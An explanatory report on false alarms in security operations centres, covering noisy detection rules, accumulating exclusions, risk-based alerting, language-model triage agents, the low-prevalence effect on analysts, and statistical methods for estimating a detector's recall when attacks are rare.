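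The true number of benign triggers is probably higher than the count, because the two SOC analysts who helped the researchers write rules to identify them flagged only clear cases. But the count also includes about 2.6 million reports that logging had failed, which have nothing to do with attacks, and another 2.7 million alerts from outside companies that the centre had hired to test its defences. Misfires have no row in the table because the researchers did not count them separately. They must be among the unknown alerts, so even this study doesn't show how often rules misfire.

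Successful attacks were also rare at the commercial SOC that Teuwen and colleagues studied. Over 390 days, two of its customers had about 30 million alerts and 42 incidents, or one incident for roughly every 700,000 alerts. An incident means that at least one step of an attack succeeded. The 30 million alerts include those from rules that the SOC had already switched off, so its analysts saw far fewer.

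Neither total is a good measure of workload. From December 2020 the research centre blocked some sources automatically, which left about 13,800 alerts a day. At 15 minutes each, reading them would take 430 analysts. The centre has nine people, so analysts cannot have reviewed most alerts individually. The survey by Alahmadi and colleagues suggests that SOCs vary widely. Nine of the 20 respondents received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, while those who received more than 100,000 worked for large enterprises with fewer than 20 analysts. Ndichu and colleagues rely largely on industry reports to describe alert volumes and backlogs across the industry.

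Some attacks never appear in the queue. Zeek's alerts revealed seven of the 11 successful attacks on the research centre between 2018 and 2022. The owners of hijacked accounts reported two more, and staff learned of the remaining two from other sources. In all four of these cases, the intruder had used a legitimate user's account, and at most stole a little data, sent some phishing emails or mined cryptocurrency. Reading Zeek's alerts faster or more carefully would not have revealed these attacks. The study covers only network alerts, so alerts from software on individual machines may have revealed more.

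Attacks that are noticed can take far longer than 15 minutes to deal with. In records going back to 2002, Yang and colleagues found that 65% of investigations with named staff involved at least two analysts. For 28 attacks since 2016, the investigation after discovery lasted an average of 53 days, measured in elapsed time rather than hours worked. Attacks started more often outside working hours, but the SOC discovered most of them during the day, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m.

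### A correct alert that nobody acted on

In 2013 attackers broke into the network of Target, a US retail chain, and installed software to steal customers' credit card data. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, whose account is second-hand, Target had bought a $1.6 million malware detection system some months earlier. The system detected the malicious software and raised an alarm. Target's security operations centre (SOC) in Bangalore noticed the alarm and escalated it to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action.

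The first tier correctly escalated the alarm to another team, and the failure happened in that team's queue. The detection system could also have deleted the file automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is common because SOCs that see many false positives don't trust software to act by itself.

They suggest that the staff in Minneapolis may have been sceptical of the new system's alarms. This is a guess, and the account omits how many other alarms the team had that day and how many were false. The case shows that a correct, high-priority alert can fail to stop a breach, but it is weaker evidence that false positives were the reason.

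Analysts at security companies have a motive to escalate too many alerts. One engineer told Alahmadi and colleagues that most of these analysts are afraid not to raise an alarm with the customer. Escalating protects the analyst if the alarm turns out to be real, but it leaves the customer to sort real alarms from false ones, and the customer may be no better at it.

### Writing quieter rules

A small number of rules cause most of the noise. The SOC that Teuwen and colleagues studied had about 290,000 rules, but only 791 of them produced alerts that analysts were meant to investigate. About 80% of those 791 raised less than one alert a day.

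The researchers examined 54 of the noisiest rules to see how the rule writers could have improved them. One common fault was looking for an indirect sign of an attack. For example, a rule might flag any program that identifies itself as the Go programming language's standard web client, because some malware does so. Many harmless programs do too, and a single one can set off an alert with every request it makes. Other rules reported every attempted attack without checking whether it had worked. The ColdFusion rule could check the server's reply and alert only if it had granted access.

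Rule writers can also add exceptions for known harmless software, or limit how often a rule alerts about the same machine. In a statistical comparison of 182 rules for web traffic, rules caused significantly more unnecessary work if they used indirect signs, ignored whether an attack had succeeded, or did not limit repeated alerts. So did rules that matched a general feature to catch more variants of an attack. Rule writers have to weigh the extra work from these broader rules against coverage, since a narrower rule may miss the next variant.

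A good rule can match a broad range of activity and still raise few alerts. One such rule, last updated in 2014, matches the kind of domain names that the Zeus malware family generates automatically. It alerts only after several lookups of these names, and at most once every two minutes. It created almost no work for analysts, and it detected an infection by different malware that generated similar names.

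Each of these improvements can hide useful information. If a rule reports only successful attacks, analysts won't see failed ones, and a failed attack from inside the network can mean an intruder is already there. Limiting repeated alerts also removes detail. At the research centre, Zeek combined many scanning alerts into summaries that left out which machines the attacker had scanned. Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only 52% of alerts until they matched the alerts with connection logs, which the centre deletes after two years.

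Deleting old rules would also have been a mistake, because ten of the 42 incidents at the commercial SOC triggered only rules that nobody had updated for more than two years, in one case for more than nine. Four others triggered only rules that were at most a week old.

Rule authors have little evidence about what their rules miss. When Vermeer and colleagues asked how to judge a rule, all 17 interviewees mentioned the number of alerts and 16 mentioned false positives, but only three mentioned missed attacks. One organisation tests new rules on customers' traffic. It can't expect a real attack during the test, so it counts an absence of alerts as a good sign, even though a rule that can't match anything because of a typo would also produce no alerts.

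Many SOCs also buy rules from vendors, who want to cover as many threats as possible, while their customers have to deal with the noise. Customers can't easily correct a bought rule because the vendor's next update undoes their changes, so they often switch it off. One vendor released a rule that treated any use of SMB1, an outdated file-sharing protocol, as malicious. A staff member at a security provider that installed the rule said "it broke everything", because many companies still used SMB1 legitimately.

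### Exclusions that accumulate

The quickest way to silence a benign trigger is to add an exclusion, a clause that stops the rule from alerting in a particular circumstance. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) gives an example from SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. The rule alerts when someone deletes or disables certain scheduled tasks in Windows, including those of the Defender antivirus program. Upgrading Defender removes its tasks and adds them again, which caused false alarms. The maintainers therefore excluded every action by an account whose name ends in a dollar sign, which in Windows indicates a machine rather than a person.

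This solved the problem, but it also stopped the rule from detecting an attacker who deletes the tasks through a machine account. The rule includes no date or condition for reconsidering the exclusion.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran wrote a program to find such changes in nine years of the collection's history, covering 8,234 revisions. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later. When the researchers checked the program against changes they had labelled by hand, 83% of the changes the program identified were genuine, and it found 91% of the genuine ones.

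An exclusion that has lasted three years may still be right. Defender, for example, presumably still replaces its tasks during upgrades. But maintainers don't seem to review the riskiest exclusions first, which is more worrying. Only one rule detects each of about a quarter of the attack techniques in the collection, and exclusions in these rules lasted about as long as those in rules whose techniques are also covered by another rule.

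Some exclusions are also easy to exploit. An attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64% of those that refer to a file's name or location by choosing the right filename. The collection is public, so attackers can read the exclusions too. They still have to know which rules a particular organisation uses, and other rules may catch them. The study covers published rules, which SOCs often adapt, and it does not show how many exclusions a typical SOC uses or how often attackers have exploited one.

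An exclusion lowers a rule's false-positive rate and may also lower its true-positive rate. The SOC sees a shorter queue the same day but may never find out that the rule has missed an attack, because a missed attack raises no alert.

### Blocking, correlation and risk scores

Automatic blocking removes alerts from the queue without turning off the rules that raised them. The research centre's system blocks internet addresses that trigger certain high-confidence rules, and it handled 44.9% of alerts during the 578 days. About 39% of the alerts it handled were benign triggers, some from security companies scanning the network with permission. Blocking these companies does little harm, but a researcher whose connection resembles an attack could lose access to the centre's computers.

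A SIEM that uses correlation raises an alarm only when it finds certain combinations of alerts and log entries. Several of the analysts in the study by Alahmadi and colleagues trusted these alarms more than those from individual tools, mainly because they had written the correlation rules to suit their own networks. The SIEM can combine only what the underlying tools report, so correlation does not help with an attack that none of them detected.

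Risk-based alerting is a more flexible form of correlation. Each alert adds points to the score of the user or machine it concerns, and an analyst receives a case only when the score passes a threshold or the alerts form a certain pattern, such as three different rules triggering on the same machine within a day. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and a large outgoing transfer may each be harmless, but together on one machine they could mean that malware is stealing data.

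*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) collects published results from adopters of risk-based alerting. One SOC reported that its share of true alerts rose from 7% to 33%, and another reported 80% fewer alerts. SOCs with disappointing results are less likely to publish them, so these figures probably overstate the method's benefits.

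The researchers then tested the idea themselves. They replaced the threshold with a ranking, so that analysts could start with the riskiest alert and continue until they ran out of time. Their score combines five assumptions about which alerts are more likely to be real:

- The rule's author gave it a high severity level.
- Many alerts concern the same machine or user within a short time.
- Those alerts come from several different rules.
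- Alerts of this type are rare.
- The alerts don't recur at regular intervals, as those from scheduled tasks often do.

The combined score averaged an AUROC of 0.92 across eight sets of alerts, compared with 0.72 for severity alone and 0.87 for the best single assumption. One set came from a real company, though its attack was simulated, and the other seven came from test networks.

At an AUROC of 0.92, an average of about 1,100 false alerts would rank above each true one in a queue of 13,800 a day. Reading those would take about 34 analysts a full day. Ranking by severity alone would put nearly 3,900 false alerts above each true one. The score is clearly better than severity, but the AUROC doesn't show how many attacks would appear among the few hundred alerts that a small team can read.

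The method may also rank quiet attacks too low. When someone at the research centre misused an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, the attack triggered only one alert. The assumptions about many alerts or several rules would not have raised that alert's rank, though its rarity might have. Yang and colleagues found that all three successful attacks in the last 578 days of their data involved unusually rare alerts or combinations of alerts. That supports the rarity assumption, but three attacks at one centre are too few to establish how well it works.

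### Language models in the first tier

SOCs can also have a language model do the work of a tier 1 analyst. The model receives an alert, searches the SIEM for related activity, and dismisses or escalates the alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tested five common ways of organising this work on 1,247 alerts from a recorded simulation, 225 of which came from attacks. The methods ranged from a single pass with a few searches to elaborate procedures in which the model checked its own conclusions. They missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts.

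The records of these investigations help explain why. When a model's searches for related activity found nothing, four of the five methods dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. An empty result may mean only that the model searched for the wrong thing or in the wrong period. When models reviewed their own decisions, they introduced more errors than they fixed. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong. The methods also made about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, even though a dismissed alert may get no further review.

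The researchers' own system, AIDA, divides the work among several agents. One proposes a decision, another looks for evidence against it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a judge decides or asks for more searches. The judge requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts.

The test was easy to pass without any investigation. Two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules would have had an F1 score of 0.989, higher than AIDA's 0.958. The result therefore gives little indication of how AIDA would perform when the same rule produces both real and harmless alerts, which is the main difficulty with benign triggers.

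The definition of a real attack also matters here. Those 220 alerts came from an attacker searching a website for hidden directories and weaknesses. The commercial SOC in the study by Teuwen and colleagues would not report most attempts of this kind unless they succeeded. A busy analyst might therefore also have dismissed some of the alerts counted as "missed" attacks.

AIDA's published figures imply that it escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, a false-positive rate of 1.2%. If one alert in 10,000 came from a successful attack and the rates stayed the same, only about 0.8% of escalated alerts would come from successful attacks. AIDA could still be very useful, because it would reduce a queue of 13,800 alerts to about 160, which five analysts could read. It is unknown whether the rates would stay the same. Only a few of the 87 main studies of automated alert screening that Ndichu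 and colleagues reviewed tested a system in a working SOC.

Human analysts are an imperfect standard for comparison. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a SOC real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% of cases correctly but could rarely give a correct reason. A language model trained on analysts' written explanations could therefore learn faulty reasoning even when the analysts' decisions were correct.

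## How frequent false alarms affect analysts' judgement

An attack that a detector flags can still get through if an analyst dismisses the alert. The share of attacks that the detector and its reviewers catch together is:

system recall = detector recall × reviewers' recall on flagged attacks

Suppose a detector flags 80 of a day's 100 attacks, along with 80 harmless sessions. Analysts recognise 90% of the flagged attacks, so they catch 72. The operator then lowers the threshold, and the detector flags 90 of the 100 attacks and 200 harmless sessions. Ten analysts can still read all 290 alerts in a day. But if the additional false alarms lead them to recognise only 75% of the flagged attacks, they catch 67 or 68, fewer than before. To catch 72 again, they would have to recognise 80%.

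The ten newly flagged attacks have low scores and may be hard to recognise, which would lower the share of flagged attacks that analysts catch but can't by itself reduce the total caught. If analysts dismissed all ten but judged the other 80 as before, they would still catch 72. The total falls only if they miss attacks they would have recognised in a shorter queue.

### An experiment with 50% and 86% false alarms

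Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested how people judge alarms when more of them are false. They recruited 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington through computing email lists, the IT security office and two security courses. Each participant played a junior analyst and judged 50 "impossible travel" alarms, where one user logs in from two cities within too short a time to travel between them. 25 of the alarms were false for one group and 43 for the other. Nobody told the participants these proportions or whether their answers were right.

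| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 25 | 26 |
| Share of real alarms escalated (mean) | 78% | 69% |
| Share of real alarms escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Share of escalated alarms that were real (mean) | 80% | 42% |
| Share of escalated alarms that were real (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Mean time per alarm | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

The difference in recall was not statistically significant, and the means and medians differed in opposite directions. But each participant in the second group had only seven real alarms, so a single miss lowered their recall by 14 percentage points, and the experiment can't rule out a moderate loss. If the means reflect a real difference, a rise in false alerts from 50% to 86% of the total would require the detector's recall to rise from 70% to about 79% to keep system recall the same.

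The second group's larger share of false alarms explains most of the fall in precision, which Layman and Roden treat as a decline in performance. The averages imply that the first group wrongly escalated between a fifth and just over a quarter of its false alarms. Someone who judged the second group's alarms in the same way would have achieved a precision of roughly 31% to 39%, close to the group's actual precision. More frequent false alarms may therefore not have changed how people judged individual alarms.

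The mix of alarms doesn't explain the additional time as easily. Participants may have taken longer because they saw too few real alarms to learn what they look like. Layman and Roden cite an earlier experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which 52% of the alarms used to train one group were real, compared with 12% for another. On a later test, the group trained on more real alarms recognised more threats and made fewer false alarms. If 15-minute reviews also took 37% longer, ten analysts would read about 233 alerts a day instead of 320, and alerts about some attacks would go unread.

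### Rare attacks and the prevalence effect

Even in the group with more false alarms, 14% of alarms were real, which is far more than in many SOC queues. *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested rarer attacks. Participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, although each participant then saw only about three attacks. *So Many Phish, So Little Time* also found that people can become worse at distinguishing phishing emails from ordinary ones when phishing is rare. However, its participants detected phishing at close to chance level in every experiment, so their ability to distinguish the two had little room to decline.

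Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which the more attacks software removes, the more likely a person is to miss one that remains. This applies to a filter that blocks attacks before anyone sees them. A detector that raises fewer false alarms has the opposite effect, because real attacks then make up a larger share of the analyst's queue. That share is the detector's precision.

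Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets the prevalence effect. Much of the evidence comes from visual search tasks, in which people look for an object among distractors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task by Wolfe and colleagues, the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

People may miss more because they have become worse at telling targets from harmless items, or because they want more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates these explanations with two numbers:

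d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −½ × [z(TPR) + z(FPR)]

These rates are the reviewer's own. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the reviewer distinguishes the two kinds of item, and the criterion, c, measures how much evidence the reviewer requires.

A reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 and a criterion of 0 recognises 89% of real attacks and mistakes 11% of false alarms for attacks. If the criterion rises to 0.75 and the reviewer's ability to tell attacks from false alarms (d′) stays the same, the reviewer recognises 69% of attacks and mistakes only 2% of false alarms for attacks. The share of attacks missed nearly triples, from 11% to 31%.

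Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, searchers' criterion for reporting a target rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity didn't change significantly. The size of the shift is uncertain, because less precise studies tended to report larger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Most studies used a prevalence of 2% to 5%, and few went below 1%.

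When attacks are rare, requiring stronger evidence before escalating an alert makes sense if the goal is to make as few mistakes as possible, because most borderline alerts are harmless. But it is a poor policy when missing an attack is hundreds of times worse than escalating a false alarm.

People may also stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. An analyst might similarly close an alert after checking fewer logs.

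Feedback strongly affects the criterion. Caruso and colleagues found a bigger shift when participants learned after every item whether they were right, probably because this kept confirming that targets were rare. In some classification experiments without feedback, the criterion shifted the other way, and people accepted weaker examples as targets. SOC analysts seldom learn the outcome of an alert immediately, so experiments with constant feedback probably overstate how many more attacks analysts would miss. The lack of feedback may also help explain why Layman and Roden found no clear loss of recall. One of their participants reported escalating many more alarms than seemed necessary, to avoid missing a threat.

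### Loss of vigilance

Attention can also decline during a long watch, whatever criterion a person starts with. In *Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016), 24 volunteers watched a simulated network display for 40 minutes. New internet addresses and port numbers appeared 8 or 16 times a minute, and participants had three seconds to press a key if a new entry matched one already in its column. They detected about 80% of matches in each of the first three ten-minute periods, but 69% in the last.

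Rarity seemed to matter mainly when the display changed quickly. At 16 updates a minute, participants detected 77% of matches when a fifth of updates contained one, and 56% when a twentieth did. At eight updates a minute, they detected 89% in both cases. This difference between the two speeds narrowly missed statistical significance, and each condition had only six participants.

The three-second limit makes the task more like watching a live display than working through a queue, where an alert stays until someone decides on it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* similarly distinguishes vigilance experiments, where signals appear briefly, from medical screening, where an image stays visible until the reader moves on.

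Analysts may still judge alerts less accurately as they tire, even when the alerts don't disappear. Ndichu and colleagues propose measuring this as the fall in an analyst's accuracy since the start of a shift. But the evidence they cite for this decline comes from practitioner reports and interviews, which record what analysts think of their own decisions rather than how many attacks they miss.

### Learned distrust

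Frequent false alarms can also make people distrust the detector, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. Layman and Roden summarise experiments in which researchers told operators that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The operators responded to about that share of its alarms. If a detector catches 90% of attacks and a quarter of its alarms are real, an operator who responds to a random quarter of the alarms would reduce the combined recall of detector and operator to about 23%.

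How people respond to alarms also depends on whether they can check them. In the earlier experiments, operators without enough information to check tended to respond to every alarm or ignore them all, while those who could check did so more often when the system was unreliable, and so took longer. SOC analysts can usually look at logs, so distrust may slow them down before it leads them to ignore alerts. Layman and Roden's participants did not start ignoring alarms when 86% were false, well above the level at which Axelsson expected people to lose trust. However, they worked for less than an hour, which gave them little time to learn to distrust the alarms.

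These problems need different remedies. A break may restore attention, but it probably won't change a criterion that an analyst has formed over months of harmless alerts. Improving the detector makes real alerts more common, but analysts who distrusted the old version may need time to notice.

### Whether professionals do the same

Experience does not seem to protect people from the prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals (radiologists or transport security officers). They also describe experiments on identifying cancerous blood cells, in which feedback raised the criterion of both experts and novices when targets were rare. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed significantly.

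These professionals examine images, whereas a SOC analyst can search for more evidence and ask colleagues what happened. Testing people in realistic security work is also difficult. In *Characterizing Human Performance*, Speed, Wheeler and colleagues (2021) simulated a guarded site where the share of alarm videos showing an intruder ranged from one in two to one in 1,000. They wanted to test security professionals but could recruit only from the general staff of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. Only 12 people took part, and the intruders were too easy to spot. Participants' criteria still shifted broadly as expected when intruders were rarer, but this is weak evidence.

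None of these experiments measured how many real attacks working SOC analysts miss as false alarms increase. The prevalence effect is well established in visual search, and analysts plausibly have the same bias, but a miss rate from baggage screening should not be used to calculate system recall.

### Reviewers' errors can depend on the detector

The formula for system recall is exact if the second factor is measured on attacks that this detector flagged at this threshold. It can give the wrong result if someone measures reviewers' performance with one detector and assumes they will do as well with another.

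In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) studied four commercial face-recognition algorithms of comparable accuracy. They selected pairs of photographs in which an algorithm had mistaken two people for one, and asked 801 untrained reviewers whether each pair showed the same person. Reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches that occurred only at looser thresholds, and 21% of those that persisted at stricter ones. A strict threshold removes the mistakes that people can easily spot and leaves pairs that look alike to people too.

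A loose threshold might produce 1,000 false matches per million comparisons, and a strict one 10. At the measured rates, reviewers would accept about 85 of the 1,000 and about 2 of the 10. The strict threshold is still far better, but if we assumed that reviewers always accept 8.5% of false matches, we would expect them to accept only 0.85 at the strict threshold, less than half the real number.

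For the hardest false matches, reviewers' error rates also varied nearly twofold between algorithms. But each algorithm contributed only three pairs of photographs at each level of difficulty, so a few unusually similar faces could explain much of the difference. With 801 reviewers, the error rates for these pairs are precise, but they may not hold for other pairs that the same algorithms would select.

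Reviewers also rejected about a third of the genuine matches. The algorithms recognised at least 99% of genuine pairs, so if untrained reviewers had the final say, system recall would fall to about 66%. Actual recall would probably be higher, because the researchers chose genuine pairs with low similarity scores. The study concerns faces, but analysts could have the same problem with intrusion alerts if the harmless activity that triggers a detector also looks suspicious to them.

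### Inserting known test cases

If analysts miss attacks because they rarely see any, a SOC could add simulated attacks to the queue. Airports do something similar, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. Their software, Threat Image Projection, inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners when they have found one.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether adding cases with known targets helps people find real ones. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained one. When the researchers added displays with a known target, followed by feedback, students found a larger share of the real targets without raising more false alarms. Further tests suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

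The benefit did not extend to targets that the test cases left out. When students had to find either a T or an O and every test case contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other. If this also holds for security alerts, a SOC that inserts only simulated password attacks would not make its analysts better at noticing data theft. It would need varied, regularly updated test cases, and even those could leave out a new method of attack.

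Test cases also take up time. In one of the experiments, students found 68.0% of targets without test cases and 75.6% with them, a relative gain of about 11%. About a quarter of the displays they viewed were test cases. A SOC already at capacity would have to read a quarter fewer real alerts to fit in that many. If it dropped alerts at random, analysts would need to recognise a third more of the attacks they read to catch as many as before. The loss would be smaller if they skipped the lowest-ranked alerts. A few test cases might be enough to help, but the experiment didn't establish the smallest useful number.

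*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven countermeasures that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more rare targets, but they also increased false alarms. Rewards may also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, although prevalence had a stronger influence than reward.

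Test cases can measure analysts' judgement even if they don't improve it. If analysts recognise 80 of 100 representative test cases, their recall is probably between about 72% and 88%. Large organisations already test ordinary employees during their normal work. In *Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), more than 50,000 Walmart employees received simulated phishing emails, and 16.81% reported them. A similar test of analysts would overstate their recall if the simulated attacks were easier to recognise than real ones or if the analysts could tell which attacks were simulated.

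## How to measure a detector when real attacks are scarce

Inserting known attacks can test both a detector and its reviewers, but it measures only recall. To predict precision, an operator also needs the false-positive rate and the prevalence of attacks. Harmless items are plentiful, so measuring the false-positive rate mostly requires testing enough of them. Measuring recall is harder, because somebody has to find attacks that the detector missed. Estimates of prevalence usually start from the alerts, so any errors in the measured recall or false-positive rate affect them too.

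### The rule of three

A detector that raises no alarm on n harmless items may still have a false-positive rate above zero. If the rate is p and the items are independent, the chance of seeing no alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. To show that a detector meets Axelsson's limit of 1 in 100,000, a tester must run it on about 300,000 harmless items without a false alarm. One false alarm raises the requirement to about 474,000. With only 1,000 harmless items, a tester can't show that the false alarm rate is below 0.3%, even if the detector raises no false alarms.

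Good detectors often fail such a test. One with a true rate of 1 in 300,000, a third of the limit, has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 300,000 items. Poor detectors can also pass if the tester tries enough of them. A detector with a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 passes 5% of the time, but among 20 such detectors that err independently, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp and colleagues, 2020) includes this kind of mistake under biased parameter selection, the pitfall of using the test data to choose a detector's settings.

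The rule also assumes the items are independent, which network sessions rarely are, because one program can cause many alerts. If 300,000 sessions come from 30 machines over one weekend, the sample contains few different programs and no end-of-month maintenance, so the true rate could be well above 1 in 100,000. Sessions from many machines over several months are better evidence, even if there are fewer.

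Erbacher recommends a separate dataset for predicting the number of false alarms, because research datasets usually contain far too many attacks. In one he cites, 40% of the items were attacks.

### Attacks in the "harmless" sample

Ordinary traffic is the easiest source of harmless items, but nobody has confirmed that all of it is harmless. Suppose a detector has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, and a tester runs it on a million sessions that include 100 unnoticed attacks. The detector raises about 80 correct alarms and 10 false ones. A tester who assumes all the traffic is harmless will count all 90 as false and report a false-positive rate of 9 in 100,000, nine times the true rate.

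The remedy is to have someone examine the 90 alerts, which takes about three days at 15 minutes each. The attacks the detector missed hardly affect the result, because 20 sessions in a million barely change the total.

Removing ambiguous cases from a test sample can make a detector look more accurate than it is. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) tested detectors of malicious Android apps. They counted an app as harmless if no antivirus program flagged it and as malware if at least four did, and left out the apps in between, about 13% of the collection they drew from. This makes the labels more reliable, but apps that antivirus programs disagree on are probably also hard for other detectors, so the error rates on the remaining apps may be lower than a user would see.

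### Misses that nobody looks for

If analysts review only alerts, every attack they confirm is one the detector caught, so recall calculated from the reviewed items is always 100%. This is an extreme case of verification bias, which arises when a test's result influences which cases get a definitive check.

If a million sessions include 100 attacks, and a detector flags 1,000 sessions and catches 80 of the attacks, the other 20 are among the 999,000 unflagged sessions. Someone who checks unflagged sessions at random will find about one missed attack for every 50,000 checked. At 15 minutes per session, ten analysts would need about 156 working days to find one.

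Checking a smaller share makes the recall estimate very erratic. If analysts check 1% of the unflagged sessions, each miss they find has to count as 100. They have an 82% chance of finding no misses, in which case the estimated recall is 100%. If they find one, the estimate is 44%.

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give the variance of the estimate when people label items at random. It follows that the number of labels needed is:

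N = R × (1 − R) / (s² × π)

When 1 in 10,000 events is an attack, estimating a recall of 80% to within five percentage points, which means a standard error of about 2.5 points, takes about 2.6 million labels. Estimating an accuracy of 80% equally well would take only 256, because every label provides information about accuracy, whereas recall can be estimated only from the attacks.

Checking a detector against attacks that come to light in other ways takes less work. At the supercomputing centre described earlier, network alerts revealed seven of the 11 known successful attacks, a recall of 64%. With so few attacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 89%. Even this range is probably too favourable, because the 11 exclude attacks that nobody noticed.

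### Sampling by score

Unflagged items with high scores are more likely to be attacks than those with low scores. A tester can therefore divide the items into groups, or strata, by score and check a random sample from each. Multiplying the share of attacks in each sample by the size of its stratum gives an estimate of the attacks in that stratum. The tester then adds these estimates separately above and below the threshold and uses the two totals to estimate recall.

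For the detector in the last example, the work might look like this:

| Stratum | Sessions | Attacks (unknown to the tester) | Sessions checked | Attacks found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 80 | 1,000 | 80 |
| Just below the threshold | 9,000 | 15 | 6,000 | 10 |
| Lower scores | 90,000 | 4 | 4,500 | 0.2 |
| Lowest scores | 900,000 | 1 | 4,500 | 0.005 |

The tester would find about ten missed attacks by checking 15,000 unflagged sessions, including 6,000 of the 9,000 just below the threshold. Checking 15,000 unflagged sessions at random would find an average of 0.3. Ten missed attacks in the 6,000 sessions suggest 15 in all 9,000. The detector caught 80 attacks, so its estimated recall is 80 / 95, or 84%, close to the true 80%.

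That estimate assumes that very few attacks have low scores, which the sample can't prove. If analysts find no attacks in 4,500 of the lowest-scoring sessions, the rule of three implies that there could still be up to 600 attacks in that stratum, and recall could be as low as about 12%. The assumption is false for the narrow detector from the comparison of performance measures, which can't tell 40% of attacks from ordinary traffic. Its misses are therefore spread evenly across the lower strata, and its scores don't help find them. Scores from a different kind of detector might help if it misses different attacks.

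The tester also has to oversample the high-scoring strata. In experiments for *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2017), sampling each stratum in proportion to its size did little better than random sampling, because nearly all the labels went to the huge low-scoring strata.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling extends this idea by giving each item its own chance of selection and correcting for it afterwards. If the tester selects an item with probability q, when purely random selection would have given it probability p, the item gets a weight of w = p / q. Recall is then:

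estimated recall = (sum of w over attacks found that were flagged) / (sum of w over all attacks found)

An item that was ten times likelier to be selected than under random selection counts as a tenth of an item. The formula that Marchant and Rubinstein use for the most efficient selection probabilities becomes fairly simple when the aim is to measure recall:

q is proportional to √(probability that the item is an attack) × R if it is unflagged, or × (1 − R) if it is flagged

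If a detector's recall is 80%, the tester should select an unflagged item four times as often as a flagged one that is equally likely to be an attack. The selection probability is also proportional to the square root of an item's chance of being an attack, so an item with a 1 in 100 chance is only ten times as likely to be selected as one with a 1 in 10,000 chance.

The tester doesn't know the recall or the attack probabilities at the start. Marchant and Rubinstein's method, OASIS, therefore estimates them as it goes along:

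1. It divides the items into strata by score and uses the scores to guess the share of positives in each.
2. It calculates the selection probabilities from these guesses, then draws a stratum and a random item from it.
3. A person labels the item.
4. It updates the estimates with the new label and returns to the second step.

Every item must always have some chance of being sampled. If the method stopped drawing from the lowest stratum, the estimate would miss any attacks there, no matter how many more labels were collected. OASIS therefore mixes in a little random sampling (0.1% in the experiments). For the same reason, Marchant and Rubinstein warn that filtering out unlikely items before sampling "injects hidden bias" into the estimates.

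In tests on record matching, the task of finding entries in two databases that refer to the same thing, OASIS needed up to 83% fewer labels than existing methods when there were about 3,000 non-matches for every match. It had no advantage when matches and non-matches were equally common. A 2020 method by the same researchers also estimates whole precision-recall curves and provides confidence intervals. After 2,000 labels, its F1 estimates were the best or equal best on six of seven datasets. One of these contained card payments, about one in 580 of them fraudulent.

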